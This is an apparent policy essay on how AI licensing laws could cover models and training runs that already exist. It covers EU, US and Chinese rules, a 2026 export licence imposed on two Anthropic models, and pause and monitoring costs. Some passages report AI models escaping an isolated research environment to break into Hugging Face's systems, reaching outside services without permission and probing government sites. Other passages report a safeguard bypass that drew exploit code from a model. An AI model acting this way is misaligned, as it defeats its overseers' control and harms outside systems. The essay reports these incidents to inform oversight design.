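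Even a developer with a good claim would probably get money rather than an order to stop the inspection. Congress has also previously required people to disclose secrets that predated the law. Section 151 of the Atomic Energy Act required anyone who "has made or hereafter makes" certain nuclear inventions to send the Atomic Energy Commission a full description, unless they had applied for a patent. Inventors usually had ninety days from completing the invention or realising its use. Congress promised compensation when it revoked patents on weapons, but an inventor who had filed just a report could only apply for an award.

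The 1934 Act protected companies' secrets in two ways, only one of which would suit AI. Companies did not have to reveal trade secrets in their SEC filings. If an AI law copied that rule, developers could withhold almost everything worth inspecting. The better rule made it illegal for SEC staff to disclose unpublished information or use it for personal gain. A company could mark part of a filing as confidential, and the SEC kept that part private unless it decided that publishing it was in the public interest.

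Parameters need more protection than training records because anyone who copies them has the model. An inspector rarely needs a copy, because reading billions of parameters reveals little and the inspector can test the model on the developer's machines. To confirm that the tested model is the one on sale, the inspector can compare hashes, which are short codes calculated from a file that change if the file changes. The law could therefore let inspectors run and examine a model on site but not take it away. This would also avoid creating a government store of valuable models that thieves could target.

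Training records are less dangerous to copy but easier to lose. Section 17 did not stop brokers from throwing out old ledgers until it took effect on 1 October 1934, nearly four months after the President signed the Act. An AI law could require developers to preserve existing records from the day it passes, even if inspections begin a year later. Storing old logs costs little, and developers would not have to admit inspectors or reveal secrets in the meantime.

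## How current AI laws and bills treat existing models

No law in force in the European Union or the United States requires AI developers in general to hold a licence. But legislators in both places have imposed other duties on companies that already had models on sale, so they had to decide when those duties would apply to the older models. The US Commerce Department went further and, for eighteen days in June 2026, required an export licence for two models that Anthropic had already released.

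### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. Its rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, began to apply on 2 August 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally count a model as general-purpose if training it took more than 10²³ calculations and it can produce language, or make images or video from text.

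The provider, usually the developer, must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft.

Under Article 111 of the EU AI Act, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for any model that was on the market before 2 August 2025. For newer models, they must comply from the day of release, although the Commission could not fine anyone until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

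Developers knew the cut-off date a year in advance, and launching a model in July 2025 instead of August could delay its duties by two years. Developers replace their leading models every few months, so many of those on sale in July 2025 will probably have been retired before the duties apply. For those models, the delay amounts to a full exemption. It should do less harm than the exemption for coal power stations did, because customers stop using old models on their own. Open-weight models are the exception, since people can keep running them for as long as they like.

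The Commission also does not require the provider of an old model to retrain it, or make it "unlearn" data, if that is impossible, if information about the training data is missing, or if finding that information would be disproportionately hard. The provider must instead disclose and justify each gap in its copyright policy and training summary. This is a sensible division because disclosing what is missing from the records costs far less than retraining a large model.

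### Models in training on the cut-off date

A developer still training a model on 2 August 2025 got no extra time, because Article 111 gives it only to models already on the market. The Commission asked developers who expected trouble complying to tell its AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration to companies that had never released a model with systemic risk. This arrangement resembles the compliance plans for the American enrichment plants, except that it set no binding schedule.

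The Commission's concession about retraining treats some similar developers differently depending on when they released their models. If two companies collected the same kind of data in 2024 without keeping good records, the one that released its model in July 2025 can rely on the concession, while the one that released in September has to negotiate.

The Commission was stricter about notification. Any company that was training, or even planning, a model with systemic risk for release after the cut-off had to report it within two weeks of that date. A developer can work out in advance whether a model will cross the line. The Commission's formula multiplies the number of chips by the running time, the top speed of each chip and the share of that speed actually used:

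*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Running at 40% of their top speed, 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ calculations a second would together do 8 × 10¹⁸ a second and pass the 10²⁵ threshold in about two weeks. A sixty-day run would end at roughly four times the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure, which is easily accurate enough to classify a run of that size before it starts.

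The Act's definition excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. However, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the rules cover a model that a company uses internally if that use is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A developer that uses an unreleased model only to help design the next one may therefore fall outside the rules.

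### When an old model is modified

An exemption for existing models depends on what counts as the same model. The Commission applies the 2027 deadline to an old model throughout its lifecycle, which includes the original developer's later work on the same large training run. A company can therefore apparently keep improving a model from July 2025 without losing the 2027 deadline. By contrast, the owner of an exempt coal plant risked losing the exemption by rebuilding the plant. But the EU's exemption has a fixed end date, which limits how much a developer can gain this way.

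A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than one-third of the computing power used to train the original. For a model trained with 10²⁵ calculations, that would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Few companies adapting a model for their own use come near that threshold. Those that exceed it must document only their changes and the new data.

*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, sets out two simple cases. If the original and modified models were both on the market before the cut-off, both have until 2027 to comply. If both came later, neither gets extra time. The case is harder when another company heavily modifies an old model after the cut-off. That company would then be putting its own model on the market for the first time, so the wording of Article 111 would seem to give it no delay, even though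 most of what it is selling is old.

### How the EU moved its own cut-off dates

The AI Act also regulates high-risk systems, such as AI products that screen job applicants or control medical devices. Existing systems are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. This exemption has no end date for private users, but public authorities, and suppliers of systems meant for them, must comply by 2 August 2030.

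The EU's cut-off for high-risk systems was originally 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed the rules because standards and national regulators were not ready. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those that are part of regulated products. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a notice by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the amendment appeared on 24 July 2026 and came into force three days later, six days before the original cut-off.

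The EU also moved the cut-off for the exemption to match the new start dates, so the postponement both gave companies more time and increased the number of systems that may never have to comply. A recruitment tool that goes on sale in early 2027 would have been a new system under the original Act. It now counts as an existing one and is exempt unless its design changes significantly. The EU could have postponed the duties but kept the original cut-off, which would have given suppliers the same extra time without exempting more systems.

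Other existing systems got much less time to comply. Since 2 August 2026, suppliers of systems that generate text, sound, images or video have had to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Suppliers of systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026. Four months is probably enough, since a supplier can often add a mark without retraining the model.

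The EU does not exempt existing systems from its outright bans. The Omnibus added a ban on certain systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or images of child abuse. This ban has applied to both old and new systems since 2 December 2026. A supplier of a general system can comply by having reasonable safeguards, so it does not have to withdraw every model that could be misused.

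### California, New York and Illinois

California was the first American state to act. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 (Center Forward, 2026). Every developer had the same three-month grace period, with no separate deadline for existing models.

The Act covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. This duty applies to the company, so it covered models already on sale as soon as the Act took effect. Any covered developer must also publish a report on a model's abilities and intended uses, but only when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an old one. It therefore does not have to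 publish a report for a model that it released in 2025 and has not substantially modified.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act follows the same approach and is due to start on 1 January 2027. Illinois adopted a similar law on 6 July 2026. *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) notes that Illinois is the only American state to require an independent audit of a developer's safety practices. An audit suits existing models well because an auditor can examine how a company monitors and corrects the models it is already selling, which a report written at release cannot cover.

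According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, published safety frameworks are also the main point of agreement among governments that regulate frontier AI. They are much easier to impose on incumbents than a licence, because a developer can keep its service running while it writes a framework and doesn't need anyone's approval of the framework to continue. For the same reason, the state laws provide little evidence of what would happen if a regulator had to judge each deployed model.

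### Registration in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* come closer to licensing. Seven government bodies published them in July 2023, and they took effect on 15 August. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing public opinion must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. In practice, a company needs official approval before it can release a chatbot to the public.

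China's generative AI Measures contain no grandfather clause and no later deadline for services already on offer, so existing providers had about a month to comply. This was easier because most of the leading Chinese chatbots were still in limited trials. Baidu had offered its Ernie Bot to invited users since March and opened it to the general public on 31 August, after receiving approval. The Measures do not apply to companies that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China.

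### Voluntary arrangements in Washington

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 created a voluntary way for AI companies to work with the government before they release frontier models. The order, as quoted in Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), gave officials sixty days to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. It also directed them to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

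A voluntary scheme needs no transition rule, because a company that ignores it breaks no law. The companies' accord with the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, but in October Conner described the result as a "de facto" licensing system. If officials can penalise a company in other ways for declining to cooperate, the company needs to know whether the unpublished arrangement covers the models it already sells.

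The government had already shown what those other means could be, ten days after the June order.

### The export licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which were the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 had the stronger safeguards and was for the public, while Mythos 5 went to a small group of partners that used it to defend computer systems.

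Anthropic received the Commerce Department's "is informed" letter at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department can use such a letter to impose a licence requirement on one company immediately, without publishing a proposed rule and inviting comments.

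Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's briefing, identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to put interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, and a rule against supplying foreign military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Yet the department required a licence for every foreign person in the world. It also departed from its published advice of 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which it told companies that letting customers use software remotely was not an export.

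According to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in the 90 minutes the department allowed, so American users lost access too, although the order did not restrict them. CEPA, a think tank, points out that those who lost access included people using the models to defend against cyberattacks.

Anthropic may have had some informal warning. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the administration had first asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Even if that is true, Anthropic and its customers would not have learned from the request that a licence requirement was coming, or what it would cover.

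Officials acted on a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software flaws despite its safeguards. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Sacks called the danger grave. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested could produce the same exploit, including some much weaker models and some made by competitors. If that is right, the order removed little danger, because the department left those other models on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result, but other researchers could repeat this kind of test. A regulator following a published procedure could have run one before withdrawing the product.

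The models came back in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | The department requires a licence, and Anthropic withdraws both models |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues |
| 26 June | The department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department ends the licence requirement for both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

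The letter of 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), worked rather like a temporary licence. It allowed organisations named in an annex to use Mythos 5, including their foreign employees, and allowed Anthropic's foreign employees to use it too. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than the version built for the public, but it returned first. This is defensible because the government knew who the listed users were and some of them ran critical infrastructure. But a company left off the list had no published standard to meet and no stated way to apply.

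To get its products back on the market, Anthropic trained a new filter, which by its own figures blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests. It also promised government evaluators earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and computing power for their research. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* describes intense daily talks between the two sides. Anthropic had already been testing models with the government for nearly two years, so some of these promises continued existing work. Still, a company whose newest products are off the market cannot easily refuse new terms, and officials could use that pressure to obtain concessions that no law requires.

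OpenAI, a competitor, also came under pressure. At the government's request, it limited the 26 June release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. No licence requirement was reported. Mayer Brown quotes the company calling this a "short-term step" while officials worked out a repeatable process.

The order ended before any court had settled whether it was lawful. Legion argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), that the department had exceeded its powers under export law. Once the requirement ended, the most urgent reason for a judge to rule was gone. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the final letter as saying that a licence is "no longer required". That wording lifted the restriction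 without giving up the department's claim that it could impose it again.

### Bills in Congress

The bills before Congress would give federal oversight a firmer legal basis, but none has become law. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Dunne describes it as an attempt to turn the three states' approach into federal law.

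According to the news site ArcaMax, the draft would require frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year to publish safety frameworks. As in California, this revenue test would cover the large incumbents regardless of when they released each model. Government testing of models would remain voluntary.

For three years, the draft would also block state laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the draft the best federal safety framework proposed so far, but thinks this clause would make it harmful on balance. If the clause cancelled state duties on the day the law passed, but developers had a year to meet the federal ones, existing models would have less oversight during that year than they have now. Congress could avoid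 this by keeping each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

On 23 July the two representatives introduced the main part of the draft as the FRONTIER Act, with four cosponsors. This took only seven weeks, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. The bill would require large developers to publish transparency reports and undergo independent audits, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Its start date would have to allow for a shortage of auditors, because existing developers may get rushed audits if every large developer needs one in the same month. The European Commission has already warned that outside evaluators of AI models are few and may use inconsistent methods at first.

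By December there were stronger proposals. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three of them: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to a licensing law because it would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A rule like this does not by itself cover models released earlier. Unless Congress sets a deadline for developers to submit those models too, the most heavily used models could be unapproved. Congress would also need to specify whether an updated version counts as a new release, because developers often change a model while keeping its name.

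Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect eighteen months after passage. A new regulator needs time to hire staff and write tests, and the radio commissioners fared badly without it. But if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028, and developers could release several generations of models before then. In 1934 the SEC had less than four months before the ban on unregistered exchanges began, so it granted listed securities temporary registration while it finished its work.

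### Gaps that recur

| Instrument | Legal force | Treatment of existing models or systems |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Law | If marketed before 2 August 2025, comply by 2 August 2027 |
| EU rules for high-risk systems | Law | Exempt until a significant design change; 2030 deadline for public authorities |
| EU marking of AI output | Law | If marketed before 2 August 2026, comply by 2 December 2026 |
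| California frontier law | Law | Company's framework applies from 1 January 2026; release report only after substantial modification |
| Chinese Measures | Law | No extra time after 15 August 2023 |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Voluntary | No duty |
| Commerce Department letter | Order, 12 to 30 June 2026 | Export licence required at once |
| SAFE AI Act | Draft bill | Most measures start after eighteen months |

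None of the laws in force offers a temporary licence. In the EU, a developer with an old general-purpose model has no new duties for that model under the AI Act until the 2027 deadline, when all of them take effect. A regulator could use the time before then to collect basic facts, such as which old models are still in use and how many people use them, but Article 111 does not require developers to report these before 2027. The Commerce Department gave the only interim permission, which it improvised after withdrawing the products.

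Legislators also rely heavily on modification to bring old models under new rules, but they define it differently. The EU uses one-third of the original computing power for other companies' changes to general-purpose models and a "significant" design change for high-risk systems, while California's test is whether a model is "substantially modified". A threshold based on computing power is easy to check, but it can miss important changes that need little computing power, which may include removing a safeguard. Anthropic's two June models differed mainly in their safeguards, and the government treated that difference as deciding who could safely have access.

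Existing laws are also weak on internal use. China's rules apply once a company offers a service to the public, and the EU's mostly apply once it puts a model on the market. California's law applies earlier, from the start of training, and requires the largest developers to report on the risks of using their own models internally, but it still lets developers decide whether to train or use a model.

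The European Commission can ask a provider to recall a model from the market, but neither a recall nor a compliance deadline can remove the copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. If such a model predates the law, a regulator can usually do no more than get the developer to stop distributing it, improve its documentation and warn users.

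## Licensing a developer with a training run under way

In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested to a Senate committee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than six months earlier. A legislature that adopted the idea now would have to design a licence for companies that already have models at every stage of development.

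An imaginary case shows how it might do so. Everything about the following company is illustrative. On the day an American licensing law takes effect, the company has:

- a model on sale, with millions of users;
- a stronger model that only its own staff use, partly to design later models;
- a training run that is 60% complete;
- an older open-weight model that anyone can download.

The run uses 50,000 chips for 200 days, of which 80 remain. Each chip can do 10¹⁵ calculations a second but works at 40% of that speed, so training will take about 3.5 × 10²⁶ calculations in total by the European Commission's formula. The run passed 10²⁶, the threshold in California's law, on its 58th day.

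### What to license

The legislature could attach the licence to the company, the run, the model or the data centre. A company licence controls conduct, such as how well the developer guards its parameters, but a careful company can still train a dangerous model. A run licence is the only one that takes effect before the model exists, though the regulator has to judge the model by the run's size and tests on a partly trained version. A model licence lets the regulator test the finished product, but by then staff may have been using it for months and thieves may have copied it.

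Data centres are attractive to a regulator because they are large and hard to hide. But the operator often does not know what its customers are computing, and closing a data centre would cut off every customer.

| | Company licence | Run licence | Model licence | Data centre licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model on sale | Covers monitoring and incident reports | Too late | Best fit | Would hurt other customers |
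| Internal model | Best fit | Too late | Useful before wider release | Shows how much computing it uses |
| Run in progress | Covers security | Best fit | Nothing finished to test | Confirms the run's size |
| Open-weight model | Stops the company distributing it | Too late | Cannot reach existing copies | Could stop large hosts running it |

The best precedent for the model already on sale is the temporary permit that radio stations got in 1927. The model should stay on sale, under conditions, until the regulator decides whether to license it, because customers already depend on it and the regulator can start testing it at once.

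The internal model may be dangerous even though it has no customers. When OpenAI moves a model from research to staff use, the model gains access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. A model licence that applied only at release would not cover this internal use. A compliance plan like those for the uranium enrichment plants would fit better, because the company could keep using the model while correcting its faults.

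A training run under way is like a half-built radio station or reactor, so the developer needs permission to continue, and the regulator should decide separately whether anyone may use the resulting model. The regulator should say at the start that permission to continue does not guarantee permission to use the model. Even so, the money already spent will put pressure on the regulator to approve its use, as happened with the Fermi reactor.

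No earlier method works well for the open-weight model, because nobody can recall released copies, even if the model later proves good at helping people make weapons. A regulator can usually reverse a mistake about the other three by pausing a run or withdrawing a product.

The law should therefore be stricter about new open-weight releases than about anything else the company does during the transition. A temporary ban on releasing the parameters of any model above the threshold would be justified, but the company could keep selling access to its models. The ban would hurt university researchers and small firms, who rely on models they can run and alter themselves, and the developer might argue that it restrains speech. The ban should end on a fixed date for any model that the regulator has not specifically refused.

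The simplest arrangement is a single company licence with a schedule that lists each model and each large run. The regulator could then refuse one entry without closing the company. Congress did something similar in 1934 when it required exchanges and the securities traded on them to be registered separately. Data centres would not need a licence, but they would have to keep records of large runs and obey an order to stop one.

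### A six-month timetable

| Day | Run complete | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | The ban on unlicensed development starts, with a grace period for existing work |
| 30 | 75% | The company files a sworn declaration |
| 60 | 90% | The company gets a temporary licence and inspectors get access |
| 80 | 100% | The run ends, and the new model stays in testing |
| 180 | | The regulator makes its full decision |

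During the first thirty days, the company may continue work that was under way before the cut-off date. It must preserve its training records, and it may not start another run above the threshold without a permit. It also may not expand the current run beyond its planned size, since otherwise it could double the run before anyone had reviewed it.

The declaration lists every model above the threshold, who uses it and for what, how much computing power went into it, and where the company stores the model's parameters. For the run under way, the company states the planned size and end date and attaches the results of its own safety tests so far. Thirty days should be enough because a developer needs most of these facts to run its business. In 1927 the radio commissioners took about six weeks to gather basic information on 732 stations, and far fewer companies train frontier models.

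If the declaration is complete, the temporary licence should follow automatically by day 60. Otherwise an understaffed regulator could shut down a company by failing to process its declaration. The licence lets inspectors test the models and read the training logs on the company's premises. It also requires the company to report serious incidents and to show that it can stop the run quickly.

Some runs would end before the declaration is due. A sixty-day run that was 60% complete on day 0, for example, would finish on day 24. The law should require the declaration by day 30 or before the run ends, whichever comes first. It should also forbid staff to use the new model for ordinary work until the company has filed the declaration.

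Training can continue between checkpoints, set here at 75%, 90% and 100% of the run. Developers save copies of a model as it trains, so the company can test a saved copy while the chips keep working. Training has to pause only if a test result crosses a threshold the regulator set beforehand, or if inspectors find a serious fault.

OpenAI has endorsed a similar requirement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before a developer continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model attempts tasks and gets rewards for good results. OpenAI would like the documents to become safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that other dangerous industries use. It admits that safety cases for AI will be hard to make as rigorous as those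 for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings behaviour that nobody planned.

Suppose the tests at 75% show nothing alarming, but at 90% the inspectors find that a single employee's account could be used to copy the new model's parameters and erase the record. Theft, like an open-weight release, can't be undone, so the regulator orders a pause until the company fixes the fault. The fix takes ten days, and the run ends on day 90 instead of day 80.

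By day 180 the regulator has to decide on the whole schedule. It licenses the model on sale because it has found no danger that would justify withdrawing it. The internal model gets a licence that limits what staff may use it for. The newly trained model has shown some skill at breaking into computer systems, so the regulator allows the company to offer it to selected security teams first and to apply for general release after three months. The open-weight model gets no licence because it has already been released, but the company must stop distributing it and tell known users about its faults.

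The regulator should bear the burden of proof only when it wants to withdraw a model that people already use. It is fair to put that burden on the developer of an unreleased model, because nobody relies on the model yet.

The law also has to settle what happens if the regulator misses day 180. Until the regulator decides, the company should be able to keep selling its existing model but not release the new one, and it should have the right to ask a court to order a decision. Neither side would then get everything it wants from a delay, whereas the makers of unproven drugs gained from every delay after 1962.

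### The cost of pausing and the cost of waiting

The direct cost of a pause is

chips × price per chip-hour × hours

Assuming a chip costs $3 an hour, the 50,000 chips in this case cost $3.6 million a day, so the ten-day pause costs $36 million. Stopping the run from day 0 until the temporary licence arrived on day 60 would have cost $216 million, even though nobody had found the run to be dangerous. Avoiding that cost is the main reason to let existing runs continue while the regulator gets organised.

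The true cost could be lower if the company uses the idle chips to serve customers or run safety tests, or higher if the pause lets a rival release first.

Abandoning a run costs much more than pausing it. The company has used $432 million worth of chip time at 60%, and $648 million by the 90% checkpoint. A regulator that expects to refuse some runs should try to do so early, because each extra day adds $3.6 million to the cost of refusing and increases the pressure not to refuse.

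Continuous monitoring is cheaper than repeated stops. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that automatic monitoring of the company's models adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed for the monitored work, though the figure varies a lot between tasks. Suppose that half of the 50,000 chips are generating the model's attempts at tasks and the developer monitors all of that work. Monitoring would require computing power equal to another 5,000 chips, at a cost of $360,000 a day. Over the 80 days left in the run, that comes to $28.8 million, the same as the cost of an eight-day pause.

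Waiting to start the law has a cost too, which a legislature can measure in models:

generations missed = delay ÷ interval between releases

Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect eighteen months after it passes. If a new leading model comes out every four months, 4.5 generations would be released in that time. The figure would be six if one comes out every three months, and three if one comes out every six months. Under the six-month timetable above, 1.5 generations would be released before the full decision at the four-month rate, but the developer would be under conditions from day 60.

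### How OpenAI stopped its own runs

A checkpoint is useful only if a developer can stop training. OpenAI did so twice in 2026. In July some of its models got out of an isolated research environment during a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release for two weeks. On 18 August its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold, and a significant number of other research jobs were waiting for safer computer systems. The company wrote that the changes had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

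On 20 September another model in training reached an outside service without permission. The monitoring system detected this within fifteen minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but staff stopped the job only about two and a half hours later, 日本時事新聞 reports. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

ChatGPT and the service OpenAI sells to other software developers kept working while the company paused training, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper 北京商报. This supports listing training runs and products separately in a licence, since a regulator could stop a run without interrupting the products. OpenAI also decided to abandon the affected run and begin a new one, so it lost more than eleven days of computing.

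OpenAI has since made stopping faster. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a central control that covers the company's research computing. According to 日本時事新聞, the control cuts off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program included no way to stop it. Output also stops if the control fails. Reinforcement learning needs the model to keep producing answers, so cutting off output also halts that kind of training. A regulator could make a similar control a licence condition and test it with unannounced drills.

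The same document describes one safety review before a model moves from research to staff use and another before public release. A licence with checkpoints would therefore add an outside official to a process that at least one large developer already follows.

OpenAI's experience is good evidence that stopping is technically possible, but weaker evidence that a developer would obey an order to stop, because OpenAI chose when to halt and when to resume. It told reporters that it would resume only when confident in its additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). A company that disagreed with the regulator about the danger, and whose rivals were still training, would probably challenge the order in court immediately.

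### Amodei's speed limit

The internal model raises a problem that neither a pause nor a release test solves. If staff use it to design its successor, and use that successor to design the next model, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help as they would have without it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

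Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for slower progress that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's, a speed limit on self-improvement, and a way for government to control the overall pace, including a power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build the technology first.

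The speed limit would require a developer that has trained a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. If new models arrive every four months, the wait would take up half to three-quarters of the time between them. Inspectors could use the wait to test the internal model before it influenced anything else.

A wait of this kind would fit easily into the temporary licence in the worked case. The company could keep using its internal model for accounts or customer service, but not for research meant to make later models more capable. This limit would be hard to enforce, because a programmer who uses the model to speed up ordinary software may also be speeding up the training system, so the company would have to log what staff asked the model to do. The law should also apply the wait to copies saved before the end of training, or a developer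 could start using an almost finished model early.

Anthropic has adopted only 14 days for itself, which Amodei calls a small first step and may lengthen. It also delayed the start of its next model's main training by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company says no incident prompted the delay and it used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Delaying a run before it starts is much cheaper than stopping one that is 60% complete, so regulators should prefer it where they can.

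In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the statistician Olle Häggström (2026) finds the offer absurdly small. He wants AI development to stop, comparing it to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. As an optimistic case, he supposes that six more generations of models would follow once self-improvement took off. Adding 14 days for each would take 12 weeks. Amodei's recommended 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, which is at least long enough for a regulator to act.

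Anthropic's choice of 14 days is also a reason to legislate. A company that believes it should wait two or three months but adopts a two-week wait presumably fears losing ground to competitors that do not wait at all. A rule that applied to all developers would remove much of that fear.

### Who would benefit from a licence

Axios reported in December 2026 that Trump adviser David Sacks had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry's leading firms shape the rules to suit themselves. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

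Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks wants to discipline developers through product liability instead of an approval regime. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks suggested that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

Liability has advantages for an industry already in operation, because it needs no new regulator and nobody has to decide which incumbents may continue. But a court usually acts after the harm, and a developer cannot pay for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth. Amodei wants a safety law as well as liability. In a passage quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he argues that a company that obeys the law should still be liable if it fails to take reasonable care. That answers part of the capture charge,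 since a firm seeking a licence for protection would want it to block lawsuits.

Some people who favour regulation share Sacks's suspicion of the companies. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that no regulation is needed, but does not want Anthropic and OpenAI to write the rules.

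How much a rule protects incumbents depends on its details. A waiting period that applies only to models stronger than any before them falls mainly on the leader and gives the followers time to catch up. Audits and resident evaluators favor large companies, because they cost a small company nearly as much as a large one. A rule that slows every company by the same amount leaves the leader ahead.

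The threshold would exempt most start-ups, because at the prices assumed above a run uses about $208 million worth of chip time before it reaches 10²⁶ calculations. For those that did need a licence, the greater danger would be the transition, when existing developers would be selling under temporary licences while a newcomer waited for its first permit. Congress could prevent this by giving newcomers the same test and the same sixty-day deadline, with no limit on the number of licences. It could also bar the regulator from considering whether the market needs another developer, a question every new trucking company faced after 1935.

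### Whether licensing could work

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2023 that licensing AI developers was neither feasible nor effective. They reasoned that as training gets cheaper, more people can build a given model, so licensing cannot stop that ability from spreading. They added that licensing may leave society dependent on a few companies whose models share the same weaknesses. They preferred to strengthen the defences of likely targets, for instance through better computer security.

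They are probably right that a licence cannot contain an ability for ever. If the price of computing halves, the $208 million run would cost $104 million. But a licence can still control what the first developers do with an ability before it spreads, and give everyone else time to prepare. It can also deal with dangers inside the developer's buildings. Better defences at Hugging Face might have limited the damage in July, but only OpenAI could have prevented its models from getting out.

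A licensing bill could also set off a rush to start training before the cut-off date. A past date, such as the day the bill was introduced, would limit the rush, but the law must also define when a run has started. If one hour of computation were enough, developers could start several runs and leave them idle. A better rule would protect a run only if it had used at least a tenth of its planned computing power by the cut-off date. Even developers that qualified would gain little, because an existing run gets time to comply but no exemption from the test.

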